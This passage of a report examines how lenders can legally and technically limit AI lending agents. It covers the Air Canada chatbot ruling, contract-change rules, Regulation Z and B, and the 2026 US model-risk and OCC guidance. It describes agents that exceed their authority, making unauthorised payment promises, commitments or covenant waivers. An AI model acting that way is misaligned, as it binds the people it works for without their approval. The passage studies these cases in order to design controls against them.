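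That proviso leaves open when an agent's unauthorised promise counts as the lender's own. With human agents, courts consider whether the agent had authority to make the promise. Actual authority comes from the principal's instructions, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that it includes whatever the agent reasonably understands to be necessary for the task. If the lender told its agent to "help borrowers stay on track", a borrower could argue that this included moving a due date, unless the lender had explicitly banned such changes.

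Apparent authority depends instead on what the borrower reasonably believes because of the lender's conduct. If the lender puts its agent in a chat window under the lender's name and invites borrowers to "sort out your payments here", a ban in the action register may not protect the lender, because the bakery has never read the register.

These doctrines fit software imperfectly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the law enforces a human agent's loyalty and care through remedies against that agent, whereas an AI agent can owe nothing. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) describe a "legal attribution gap" in which today's technical protocols can confirm that an agent had access to a system but not who is legally responsible for its acts. They also argue that published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their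 instructions, which would make it harder for a deployer to claim that it could not have foreseen this.

*Acting with AI* (2026) considers an agent that is asked to arrange meetings at Davos and commits its user to a five-figure sponsorship. The paper argues that the user's general request shouldn't authorise the payment, and that the developer, tool provider or deployer may be liable if it let the agent negotiate without spending caps or a confirmation step. This is a proposal, not settled law, but it would count against a lender that had left its agent free to discuss repayment terms.

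A separate rule covers borrowers' own mistakes. Suppose the bakery's owner means to draw $3,000 from a credit line but types $30,000. Under the National Conference of Commissioners' model law, an individual can undo such an error if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, return the money as instructed and not have benefited from it. The lender can't exclude this right by contract, but it can show a confirmation screen that gives the owner a chance to catch the mistake.

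### The Air Canada chatbot ruling

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's promise comes from a Canadian small-claims case. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

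In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation over inaccurate information from its chatbot. He found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the information was accurate, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and he held that customers don't have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

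Rivers did not hold that the chatbot had changed the contract. The difference between changing a contract and misrepresenting it could affect what a lender owes. If an agent wrongly told the bakery that it could postpone two payments without interest, the bakery would seek to enforce the postponement under a contract claim, but under a misrepresentation claim it would seek the losses caused by relying on the statement, such as late fees.

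The ruling carries little weight as precedent. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision. The tribunal decided the case on written submissions, under rules that let it accept evidence a court might exclude. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. The airline didn't explain its argument about the chatbot or produce the contract terms it said protected it, so a well-prepared defence might have done better. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for legal academics, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

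The result is less surprising than the publicity suggested. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as an incremental development from earlier cases on pre-programmed tools. A US lender would face different precedents, but would be unwise to rely on the argument that failed for Air Canada or to assume that a link to the correct terms excuses a wrong answer.

### Can the contract rule out accidental promises?

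The lender could write into each loan agreement that no change is valid unless both sides sign it. In *MWB v. Rock Advertising* (2018), the UK Supreme Court upheld such a clause against a tenant of serviced offices that had agreed a new payment schedule with a credit controller over the phone. The court said estoppel might still apply, but would require more than the informal promise itself. Estoppel can stop a party from relying on a clause after leading the other to act as if it didn't apply.

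The rules vary by US state. In Minnesota, a borrower generally cannot sue on a credit agreement, or on a promise to extend instalments, unless it is in writing and both sides have signed it. But a chat message may count as writing. In an example from the comments to the model law, two emails that end with typed names satisfy the requirement for a signed writing. An agent that signs off with the lender's name could therefore create a signed writing that the lender did not intend.

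The contract should name the only channel through which the lender signs changes and state that chat messages don't count. A general warning that "the assistant may make mistakes" offers less protection. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts may refuse to enforce disclaimers that put all the responsibility on users. Even if the clause is valid, the lender still has to deal with an angry borrower who followed the agent's advice.

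### Which notice and consent rules apply

In the US, the strictest rules on changing terms cover consumer credit cards. Under Regulation Z, an issuer must generally give 45 days' notice before a significant change takes effect. It usually can't raise the rate on new purchases in the account's first year. It can raise the rate on an existing balance only in limited cases, such as when the cardholder is more than 60 days late. Cardholders can reject some changes, but not a rate increase on new purchases.

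Regulation Z also treats the four acts differently. A rate that rises with a public index outside the issuer's control needs no 45-day notice, because the issuer is applying an agreed formula. A reduction in a charge does not need the notice either. An agent that classified both formula resets and margin increases as "rate updates" could therefore break the law by increasing a margin without the required notice.

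Regulation B protects businesses as well as consumers. An unfavourable change to one borrower's account counts as an adverse action, so the lender must send the notice described in the previous section. Exceptions cover changes the borrower expressly agreed to, changes to all or substantially all of a class of accounts, and action connected with default, delinquency or inactivity on the account. None of these exceptions would apply if the lender raised only the bakery's rate because its sales had fallen.

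The EU's second Consumer Credit Directive requires a lender to describe a proposed contract change before making it, and to say whether the consumer must consent and when the change will take effect. For a rate that follows a published reference rate, the parties can agree on periodic notices instead. Separate EU rules on unfair terms let courts strike out clauses that allow a business to change a consumer's contract without a valid reason stated in the contract, though the rules allow some leeway for interest rates.

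In the UK, a lender that uses a contractual power to vary an agreement covered by the Consumer Credit Act 1974 must give notice before the change takes effect. If the lender and borrower agree on the change instead, the new agreement may have to meet the Act's rules on form, and a mistake can leave the lender unable to enforce the agreement without a court order.

Most of these rules don't reach the example lender's business loans:

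| Rule | Does it protect a business borrower? |
|---|---|
| Regulation Z's notice and repricing rules | No |
| Regulation B's adverse-action rules | Yes |
| E-SIGN's rules on consent to electronic disclosures | No |
| EU rules on changing consumer credit and on unfair terms | No |
| UK Consumer Credit Act | Sometimes: it covers business loans up to £25,000 to sole traders and small partnerships, but not to companies |

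Under contract law, the lender needs the bakery's consent to change a term unless the signed agreement gives the lender the power to change it.

### Templates, fixed figures and a closed menu

The safest design keeps the language model from writing terms at all. Lending Agent's *Safety overview* describes a consumer-credit demonstration in which fixed code calculates the rate, monthly payment and total payable. The software stores required disclosures word for word. The model can request one by its reference number, and the screen displays the stored text. The overview reports no results from live lending, but the bakery's lender could apply the same principle to loan agreements.

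The lender's lawyers would approve a small set of templates, with fixed wording and blanks for names, dates and amounts. Credit staff would approve a fixed list of offers. For a new loan, the agent would submit only the borrower's reference and an option code, such as "36 months, standard price". Fixed code would look up the price, calculate the payments and fill in the blanks. The agent could explain the offer but couldn't change its figures.

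The agent needs to read signed agreements to answer questions, but it should not be able to edit them. It should also use the version the borrower signed. If the lender reduced its late fee last year, an agent that consulted the current template would quote the wrong fee to anyone with an older loan.

Before the lender issues a document, the enforcement point compares it with the approved template. It blocks the document unless the fixed wording matches exactly and every figure in the blanks matches the one the code calculated.

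The lender should repeat the comparison when the customer returns the document, because software that checks only outgoing documents would miss any changes the customer made. In 2008, a Russian customer named Dmitry Agarkov rewrote a credit-card agreement from Tinkoff Credit Systems to remove the interest and fees, and the bank signed it without noticing. In 2013, a court held the bank to his version.

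Each night, the lender can also compare the rate, fees and schedule in the loan ledger with the signed agreement. This would detect a change however it was made, including by staff mistake. The lender should investigate blocked attempts too. In a sample profile for a financial-crime agent, Hsu and colleagues set the tolerance for several forbidden actions at zero attempts, so even a failed attempt exceeds it.

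*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends restricting some customer-facing agents to standard answers or a fixed catalogue, though this makes them less flexible. It also notes that customers increasingly send their own agents. If the bakery's bookkeeping agent asked for a payment holiday in 500 different ways, a fixed catalogue would give it the same choices every time.

### Checking what the agent tells borrowers

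Document templates don't control what the agent says in conversation. When a borrower asks about a due date, balance, fee or rate, software can insert the figure from the loan record into an approved sentence. The agent can choose the sentence and add a greeting, but it can't change the approved wording or the figure, which the borrower will rely on.

Other replies need a check for accidental promises before they go out. A search for phrases such as "you can skip" or "we won't charge" is easy to run but misses "don't worry about November". A second language model would catch more promises, but it would also stop some harmless replies. Suppose the agent sends 5,000 free-text replies a week and 1% contain a promise. A checker that catches 90% of the promises and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless replies would stop 45 promises and 99 harmless replies, and five promises would still reach borrowers.

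Reducing the number of free-text replies is therefore more reliable than searching for a perfect checker. Staff should also read a random sample of sent messages. When they find a wrong statement, they should correct it the same day and ask whether the borrower has already acted on it. If so, an officer can decide whether to honour it. Air Canada spent three months corresponding with Moffatt and then defended a claim over C$880.

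### The bakery asks for two months off

On the 10th, a year into its loan, the bakery's owner writes that the oven has broken and asks to skip the next two payments. The first is due on the 15th. An agent that simply agreed would leave the lender and the bakery to argue about what "skip" meant:

| Possible meaning | Monthly payment afterwards | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| The lender forgives both payments | $996 | The lender gives up $1,993 |
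| The loan runs two months longer with no interest for the break | $996 | The lender gives up about $423 |
| Interest builds up and the loan runs two months longer | $1,016 | The bakery pays $481 more in total |
| Interest builds up and the loan ends on the original date | $1,098 | The bakery pays $248 more in total |

Of the two options that charge interest, the cheaper one has the higher monthly payment, which could be a problem for a business that has just run out of cash. The owner needs to know both the total cost and the monthly payment to choose.

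The software first checks whether the signed agreement already gives the bakery a payment holiday, which the agent could process itself. If it doesn't, the agent passes on the request in the owner's exact words, without approving or refusing it. It also tells the owner, in approved text, that the $996.43 remains due on the 15th unless the bakery and the lender sign a change.

If the agreement gives no such right, the case goes to a servicing officer, who must handle it before the 15th. The officer calls the owner, who expects an insurance payment in six weeks. They agree on the third option, so the loan runs two months longer and interest keeps accruing. Fixed code calculates the new schedule, the template software produces the amendment, and both sides sign it. The officer then updates the ledger using their own login.

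The lender also has to cancel the automatic collection scheduled for the 15th. Otherwise, even with a valid amendment, the lender would take $996.43 from an account the owner thought was safe.

### Does the ban delay help for people in difficulty?

If the officer is away until the 16th, the control hurts a borrower it is meant to protect. Delays also grow when borrowers most need help. Suppose a flood prompts 600 borrowers to ask for relief in one week. At 45 minutes each, the requests would take 450 hours, or the full productive time of 15 officers that week.

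The lender can avoid much of this by deciding in advance what relief it will offer. A credit officer might approve two standard options, a two-month payment break that extends the loan and one that keeps the original end date, both with interest. To qualify, a borrower would need to have made at least six payments, be less than 30 days late, have received no relief in the past year and have no open conflict signal. Fixed code would check these conditions and display the cost of each option. The owner would choose an option and confirm it, and the lender's signing system would issue the approved amendment.

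An approved relief option still changes the contract, but a named officer has set its terms in a standing offer, and the agent only shows that offer to borrowers who qualify. The register should list "present approved relief option" as a separate permitted action and continue to forbid payment holidays that the agent devises. For new loans, the lender can also put the options in the original agreement.

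Relief by rule has a large precedent. In March 2020, the US CARES Act let borrowers with federally backed mortgages pause payments for up to 180 days by declaring a hardship caused by the pandemic, without supplying further documents. The process was quick, but many borrowers feared that they would owe all the missed payments at once when the pause ended. So in April the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which back a large share of US mortgages, required no such lump sum. A lender's relief menu should explain how repayment works before the borrower accepts.

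If the menu handled 80% of the flood requests, 120 would remain, enough work for three officers. Those 120 would include many of the hardest cases, such as a borrower who is already two months behind or has no prospect of reopening, and the ban would still delay help for them. The lender can reduce the harm by adding one more approved measure, which pauses collection and late fees for five working days while an officer decides. The software would send the borrower a fixed message about what the pause covers and whether interest continues.

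A menu can also encourage bad choices, because people in trouble may take the first option they see or believe nothing else is available. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Agency and Control*, part of a standard for consumer financial products, calls for products to connect people in distress to a live representative and avoid sales pressure. The bakery is a business, but its lender could follow the same standard by offering a conversation with an officer beside every option and keeping new loans off the relief screen.

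The menu needs its own limit, because a fault could lead the agent to offer relief to every borrower. The lender might pause automatic relief after 100 cases in a day until a credit officer has checked the cause. If borrowers need relief because of a flood, the officer should raise the limit for a fixed period. Before adding an option to the menu, the lender could apply some of the conditions that de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues set for giving an agent more authority, including stress tests, a way to reverse the change and an expiry date.

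EU and UK rules are another reason to prepare relief early. The EU directive requires lenders to exercise reasonable forbearance, where appropriate, before they take enforcement action against a consumer. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's rules require forbearance for borrowers in or approaching arrears on regulated credit. These rules don't create a general right to a payment holiday or cover US business loans.

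### Credit-limit cuts, fee waivers and covenant waivers

Cutting a credit limit doesn't change the contract if the agreement already lets the lender do so. But in *K.M.C. v. Irving Trust* (1985), a US appeals court upheld a $7.5 million award against a bank that had refused, without notice, to advance $800,000 under a grocery wholesaler's credit line. Other courts have criticised the decision and given more weight to the wording of the contract, but it shows that a lender may be liable even for using a power the contract gives it.

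The example lender should therefore keep escalating limit cuts to an officer instead of forbidding them. The officer can check whether the bakery has outgoing payments pending and whether the cut requires an adverse-action notice. On consumer cards, Regulation Z requires 45 days' notice before an issuer charges a fee or penalty rate solely because the borrower has exceeded a newly reduced limit.

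Waiving one $40 late fee doesn't change the fee for later months. Waivers become a problem when the agent grants them repeatedly, because borrowers may come to expect them, or when it grants them only to borrowers who argue well. The lender can move simple waivers into the permitted class by setting a fixed rule, such as one waiver a year if the payment arrived within three days of its due date. Software would apply the rule to everyone who met it, whether or not they complained. The approved message would name the fee and state that future late fees still apply. All other waivers would go to a person.

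A covenant is a promise about how the borrower will behave during the loan. The agent should stay forbidden from waiving one, even though a waiver costs the lender nothing on the day. Suppose the bakery has promised to send accounts every quarter and to take no other loans without permission. It sends the accounts six weeks late, and they show a second loan. If the lender waives the breach, it may lose its right to demand early repayment just as the risk is rising. The decision depends on the bakery's prospects and on what the lender wants in return, so it can't be made from a fixed menu of options.

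The agent has to avoid waiving a covenant by accident. A bakery might send in accounts showing a second loan that breaches a covenant. If the agent replies "thanks, that's all in order", the bakery could later argue that the lender had accepted the loan. The approved reply would confirm receipt of the accounts and state that the lender hadn't waived any of its rights. The agent would then refer the breach to an officer, showing the covenant and the new debt side by side.

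## How the limits fit model-risk rules

Banks were already using model risk management to control software that influences lending before anyone let an agent approve loans. Model risk management is a bank's practice of developing, validating, monitoring and governing the quantitative models it relies on. If the bakery's lender is a US bank, its staff need to work out which parts of the new system belong in that programme. Federal guidance covers the credit model that the agent uses but not the agent itself, and it covers only some of the ceilings and triggers.

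### The 2011 guidance

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The guidance addressed harm from errors in a model and from using a sound model for a purpose it didn't suit. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers validate them, and continue comparing the models' output with what happened.

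The 2011 definition of a model, which the consulting firm Protiviti (2026) compares with the current one, was broad. It covered any quantitative method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn data into estimates. A bank that read this literally could end up validating some simple spreadsheets. Small banks also came to treat yearly validation as compulsory. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that the guidance didn't require it.

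### The April 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 26-2 and the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13.

The agencies now define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce numerical estimates. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) points out that they added the word "complex" and dropped the reference to mathematical theories. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, as well as rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind its design or use.

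A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but other kinds of AI remain covered. Under the same footnote, banks should let their existing risk management and governance practices guide the controls on anything the guidance doesn't cover, so the exclusion doesn't permit a bank to leave an agent uncontrolled.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The bakery's lender is far smaller. If all its loans ran for 36 months at 12%, like the bakery's, lending $18 million a week would eventually build a loan book of about $1.5 billion, a twentieth of $30 billion. The guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank if it has many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. A lender that automates hundreds of business loans a week might well fit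 that description.

The guidance isn't binding, even for a large bank. The agencies state that they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from managing model risk badly. Examiners would therefore be unlikely to criticise a bank just for skipping one recommended report, but they could object if it kept using a model it knew was broken to make loans, whether or not the guidance existed.

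### Which parts of the lender's system are models?

The agencies haven't classified a system like the example lender's. The table is an interpretation of their definition and exclusions, and a bank's lawyers or examiners might disagree with parts of it.

| Part of the system | Does SR 26-2 cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Credit model that estimates the probability of default | Yes | It uses statistics to produce an estimate and is neither generative nor agentic |
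| Agent that gathers evidence and approves loans | No | The agencies exclude agentic AI |
| Second language model that looks for flaws in an approval | No | The agencies exclude generative AI |
| $50,000 per-action ceiling | Probably not | Software adds up the borrower's debts and compares two amounts |
| $11.9 million rolling ceiling | Probably not | The check is arithmetic, though the amount depends on assumed losses |
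| Conflict trigger at a round 20%, chosen by an officer | Probably not | It is a fixed rule |
| Conflict trigger at 18%, estimated from 199 past cases | Probably | A statistical method sets the limit |
| Internal-confidence trigger | Unclear | It applies a statistical threshold to a signal from inside a language model |

The rolling ceiling might count as a model. Rule-based software falls outside the definition only if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies it, and the lender based the $11.9 million on an assumed default rate and loss given default. An examiner could argue that these assumptions count as theory. But the lender calculated the ceiling from them with one subtraction, one multiplication and one division, which is hard to call complex. If credit risk staff replaced the assumed 25% default rate with a simulation of defaults in thousands of recessions, the simulation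 would probably be a model, even though the resulting ceiling would still be a fixed number.

The main reason to include the statistical conflict trigger in the model inventory is that its 5% false-alarm rate depends on new applicants resembling the old ones. That assumption can fail without anyone noticing, and a validator's job is to look for such assumptions. The lender could argue for leaving the trigger out, since ranking 199 revenue gaps and picking the 190th isn't complex either, but adding an entry to the inventory takes less work than a long argument about the word "complex".

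The guidance probably covers a trigger that can only send more cases to a person, but it does not cover the agent that can lend $11.9 million in a week. A lender that divided its validation budget according to the guidance's scope would spend too little on the agent, where the risk is greater.

### How the agent affects the credit model's file

Even if a bank treats an agent as outside the scope of its model-risk rules, the agent's behaviour still belongs in the credit model's file. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, even an accurate model can carry high risk if misapplied, and the guidance recommends further analysis and a review of controls when a bank extends a model to a new use. Giving an agent an existing credit score is arguably a new use.

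Suppose the lender's validators approved its credit model when only officers used it, to rank applicants by score and review the riskiest most closely. This works tolerably well even if every probability is too high, as long as the order is right. The agent, however, puts the probability into the expected-loss formula and compares the result with a limit, so the probability itself must be accurate. A model with raw probabilities as inaccurate as those in Tiwari's prototype might still rank borrowers usefully, but no agent should calculate a loss from them.

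Under the guidance, banks should also consider risk across models that share data, assumptions or methods. The example lender's main credit model and the older one it keeps as a check may make the same errors if both were trained on the same past loans. Validators who examined each model separately could pass both without noticing the shared errors.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

Bulletin 2026-54, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), announced a supervisory framework for examiners on 4 November. The framework covers agents, which the OCC had excluded from the model-risk guidance more than six months earlier. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence, taken from an executive order. The OCC applies it to ordinary AI systems as well as to the technology's future potential, so the term doesn't imply that a system is more intelligent than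 people.

The OCC's framework is a tool for examiners and sets no new requirements. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks don't need to set a separate risk appetite for it. Bad loans made by an agent still count as credit risk, and broken promises to borrowers as compliance risk. The OCC expects to revise the document regularly. It says it used AI to help prepare the text, which a person reviewed, edited and approved.

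According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Many will probably do so anyway to prepare for examiners' questions. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) notes that examiners may refer to the framework in upcoming examinations.

The November framework's central idea is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The April guidance instead defines its scope by method. A short script that paid out loans by fixed rules would fall outside its definition of a model, yet the November framework could place that script among a bank's most serious risks.

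The framework has 16 components grouped under six pillars. For the bakery's lender, most of the evidence already exists:

| Pillar | What an examiner considers | What the lender could show |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the agent may take | The action register |
| Risk | What happens if its actions are wrong | The fault scenarios behind the ceilings |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | The enforcement point and the triggers |
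| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | The named credit officer and the reviewers' workload |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and carry on | The kill switch, and officers able to lend without the agent |
| Assurance | Whether the controls keep working | Logs, test results and audits |

### Purpose statements that somebody can test

The first component covers what an agent is for. Mayer Brown reports that the OCC suggests a bank write the agent's boundaries "in terms that can be tested" and separate what the agent may do alone from what requires review, approval, abstention or escalation.

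"The agent supports responsible lending to small businesses" would fail that standard, since no result could show that the agent had broken it. The bakery's lender could write this instead:

- The agent may approve an unsecured loan if the borrower and its connected businesses would then owe no more than $50,000.
- It may commit no more than $11.9 million in any five working days.
- It must escalate an application if deposits are more than 18% below declared revenue.
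- It may not change the terms of a signed agreement.

A tester can now submit an application that would bring the total to $50,001, or one with a 19% gap, and check whether each reaches an officer. An examiner can compare the statement with the log. The statement should also name the systems the agent can read and the people who may start it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) includes both in its list of details.

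A purpose statement can become outdated when the lender uses the agent in a new way, even if the language model stays the same. Suppose the agent begins by drafting credit memos for officers, and a year later the lender puts it in a chat window for borrowers. A statement written for internal memos doesn't cover those conversations. The OCC suggests that a move from internal research to customer-facing work may call for another review.

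### Four illustrative tiers

The framework also sketches four tiers of risk. The full table appears in Crowell & Moring's summary, and these are the entries closest to lending:

| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts with little or no human control, and the action is hard to reverse and has a large effect | Real-time credit decisions, autonomous payments |
| 2, high | Acts under human monitoring, or carries great weight in a decision | AI-assisted underwriting, messages that an agent sends to customers |
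| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve, with limited sensitive data | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos |
| 4, low | Handles no customer or financial data and takes no action | General questions from employees |

One agent can have uses in several tiers. Approving the bakery's loan belongs in Tier 1, because the lender's agent makes the credit decision by itself. Writing to the bakery about a missed instalment is probably in Tier 2, and summarising a policy document for an officer's memo is possibly in Tier 3.

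It is safer to treat an agent that approves loans alone as Tier 1 at any ceiling above zero than to assume a low ceiling moves it into Tier 2. Steptoe lists seven factors behind the tiers: the consequences of the decision, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance (where the system comes from). A $50,000 ceiling reduces the financial impact of one mistake but doesn't change the other six factors. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, the framework has no formula for weighing the factors and no fixed set of controls for each tier.

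Holding each payout for a day, as suggested earlier for catching fraud, would give the lender a better argument. The OCC distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a "human on the loop", who watches and can step in. With a one-day hold, staff could cancel a mistaken payout before the money left. But they would have to look at the loans, and Crowell & Moring quote the framework's warning against reducing the human role to "a nominal click". At its ceiling the agent approves about 79 loans a day. Ten minutes on each comes to 13 hours of work, more than one person with a monitoring screen could do.

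### Adapting validation to an agent

The framework's section on model risk management borrows from the guidance that excludes agents. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, some of the established principles may be instructive, but a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work. Reasons to adapt it include how fast the system changes, how much its output varies and how much it relies on outside suppliers.

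A validator can freeze one version of the credit model, run it on loans from a later year and compare predicted defaults with actual ones. Repeating the test gives the same numbers. The agent is harder to validate this way because it may take different steps when given the same file again, and its supplier may update the language model the following week. Steptoe notes that validation at a single point in time may be insufficient for such systems.

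The lender has to decide what counts as a version of its agent. A change to the language model, the instructions, the tools, the documents the agent can search or the escalation triggers can alter its decisions, so the inventory should record all of them together and treat a change to any one as a new version. Minor changes could get a short check and major ones a full validation. Otherwise, correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions would require as much validation as replacing the language model, and staff would soon find ways around the process.

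Suppliers make this harder. Under the April guidance, a bank should understand and monitor a vendor's product even if it never sees the code or data. With agents, a lender might buy loan-processing software from one company and find that it runs on a language model from a second, with which the lender has no contract. According to the National Law Review's summary, the bank remains accountable in that case. The lender should at least require its direct supplier to give notice before the underlying model changes, because the ceilings are based on evidence about the old one.

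A system can also do damage while running without technical faults. According to another summary in the National Law Review, the framework covers this possibility and mentions circuit breakers, rate limits and restricted permissions as safeguards. A dashboard showing 100% uptime would not have shown the bakery's lender that its agent had stopped taking applicants' debts into account.

### When a weakness becomes a formal finding

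Examiners can record a serious problem as a "matter requiring attention", which obliges the bank to correct it. New OCC and FDIC standards for doing this took effect on 2 November 2026. Crowell & Moring explain that the bank must have actually violated a banking-related law or regulation, or have followed an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk, so departing from the framework isn't enough by itself.

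An examiner might raise a concern if the bakery's lender had no circuit breaker, but that alone wouldn't justify a formal finding. If the agent refused the bakery's application and never sent the notice that Regulation B requires, the lender would have broken an existing rule. An agent with no rolling ceiling is harder to classify. An examiner might call this imprudent even before any loss occurred, and that judgment would depend on how much the agent could lend compared with the bank's capital.

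The framework applies only to institutions that the OCC supervises: national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. Other regulators examine state-licensed lenders. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors published its own AI framework in September 2026, which Steptoe describes as similarly risk-based.

### What examiners have been asking

Banks were answering questions about AI well before the framework appeared. According to the June report carried by CNA, examiners asked about kill switches, and also whether vendors' subcontractors met the bank's standards, whether a tool could infer data it wasn't allowed to see, and whether the bank could leave a supplier after a safety breach. One source said AI now came up in every examination.

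By October, the questions had moved closer to the subject of agents' limits. A Reuters report in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) said that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were asking banks of all sizes:

- what limits they place on AI systems
- how they monitor and approve the systems' actions
- whether they can trace and audit an agent's decisions
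- what stops an agent from exceeding its authority
- whether people remain involved in key decisions
- how they would shut an autonomous system down.

The list comes from unnamed sources, and the agencies declined to comment. The US inquiries centred on uses such as cyber defence, so they don't show that examiners were testing lending agents in particular. Still, a lender with an enforcement point could answer most of the questions from its log, while one that relied on written instructions would struggle with the fourth question.

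According to both reports, the regulators were gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do. In the OCC's April bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies promised a more formal step, a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. The request was still only planned in June, according to CNA, and in July, according to the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The three agencies appear not to have issued it by the end of November.

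The FDIC has also published a request, this one about its technology examinations. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the agency asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from properly controlled experiments. A low ceiling is one plausible answer, since a trial that can commit only $100,000 is easier to defend than one with no limit.

### What a ceiling does in a model-risk file

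The April guidance distinguishes between a model's inherent risk, which comes from its assumptions, complexity and data, and its exposure, which is how much business depends on it. Exposure and purpose together determine how material the model is, and so how much scrutiny it deserves. The guidance doesn't apply to the agent, but this distinction is the clearest way to describe what a ceiling achieves.

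A ceiling reduces exposure but not inherent risk. If the lender halved its rolling ceiling to $5.95 million, the expected loss from the fault that hides applicants' debts would fall from $1.5 million to $750,000. The agent would still overlook debts just as often, and the lender would lose as much on each bad loan. Citing the ceiling in a file as evidence of the agent's quality therefore confuses exposure with inherent risk.

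The ceiling doesn't reduce the credit model's exposure either. Once the agent has used up its $11.9 million, officers decide the remaining loans with the same model's help, so its estimates still influence all $18 million of weekly lending. The agent's limit therefore doesn't justify validating the credit model less thoroughly.

When a bank has to use a model before validation is complete, the guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. Such a limit allows time for validation but doesn't replace it. The lender could likewise start a new agent with a ceiling of $1 million over five working days, enough for 33 average loans. With the same fault, the expected extra loss would be $126,000. The low ceiling should stay until validation is complete, even if the first month goes well, because few of those borrowers would have had time to default.

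Each limit also needs an entry in the file. For the rolling ceiling, it might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the expected extra loss from a fault to $1.5 million |
| Assumptions | 25% of borrowers default, the lender loses 60% of the debt, and staff take five working days to find and stop the fault |
| Owner | The credit officer accountable for the ceilings |
| Independent reviewer | A validator who had no part in building the agent or setting the amount |
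| Location | The enforcement point, immediately before the loan ledger |
| Reasons to reassess | A new version of the agent, a new loan product, slower detection, or a proposal to raise the ceiling |
| Temporary changes | End automatically on a recorded date |

The reviewer provides what the guidance calls "effective challenge", which requires enough expertise to find a flaw, enough independence to report it and enough standing to get it fixed. A small lender may have nobody who meets all three conditions, in which case it could hire an outside reviewer. The agencies give more weight to the rigour of a review than to the reviewer's position in the organisation, so an outside review can be as good as an internal one, provided the head of sales can't ignore the findings.

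### Raising and lowering a limit

Suppose the sales team asks for a rolling ceiling of $18 million so that routine loans no longer wait for officers. If staff still need five days to stop a fault, the expected extra loss rises to about $2.27 million, 50% more than the board accepted. The sales team should therefore either show that staff can find and stop a fault in about three and a third days or ask the board to tolerate a higher loss. An agent's good record can't replace either step, because it may show that faults are rare, but the ceiling is there to limit the loss when one occurs.

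Raising the per-action ceiling from $50,000 to $100,000 would let the agent decide loans for larger businesses, which may have several owners, more debts and accounts at more than one bank. The rolling ceiling would still cap the total, but the agent's record with bakeries that borrow $30,000 is weak evidence of how well it would handle these larger loans. Steptoe says more generally that giving an agent more authority can materially change its risk even if the underlying model stays the same.

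Lowering a limit shouldn't need the same process. As with the kill switch, anyone on duty should be able to act at once and write the justification afterwards. But a cut creates more work for loan officers. Halving the rolling ceiling would send them about 198 more loans a week, or roughly 150 hours of reviews at 45 minutes each. Unless the lender plans for that extra work, a cut meant to reduce the risk of bad loans will increase the risk of careless reviews.

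### The UK, Canada and Singapore

Other countries have set different boundaries, and CRA describes international approaches as increasingly divergent. The descriptions below cover the original versions of three documents, so a lender should check for later changes before relying on them.

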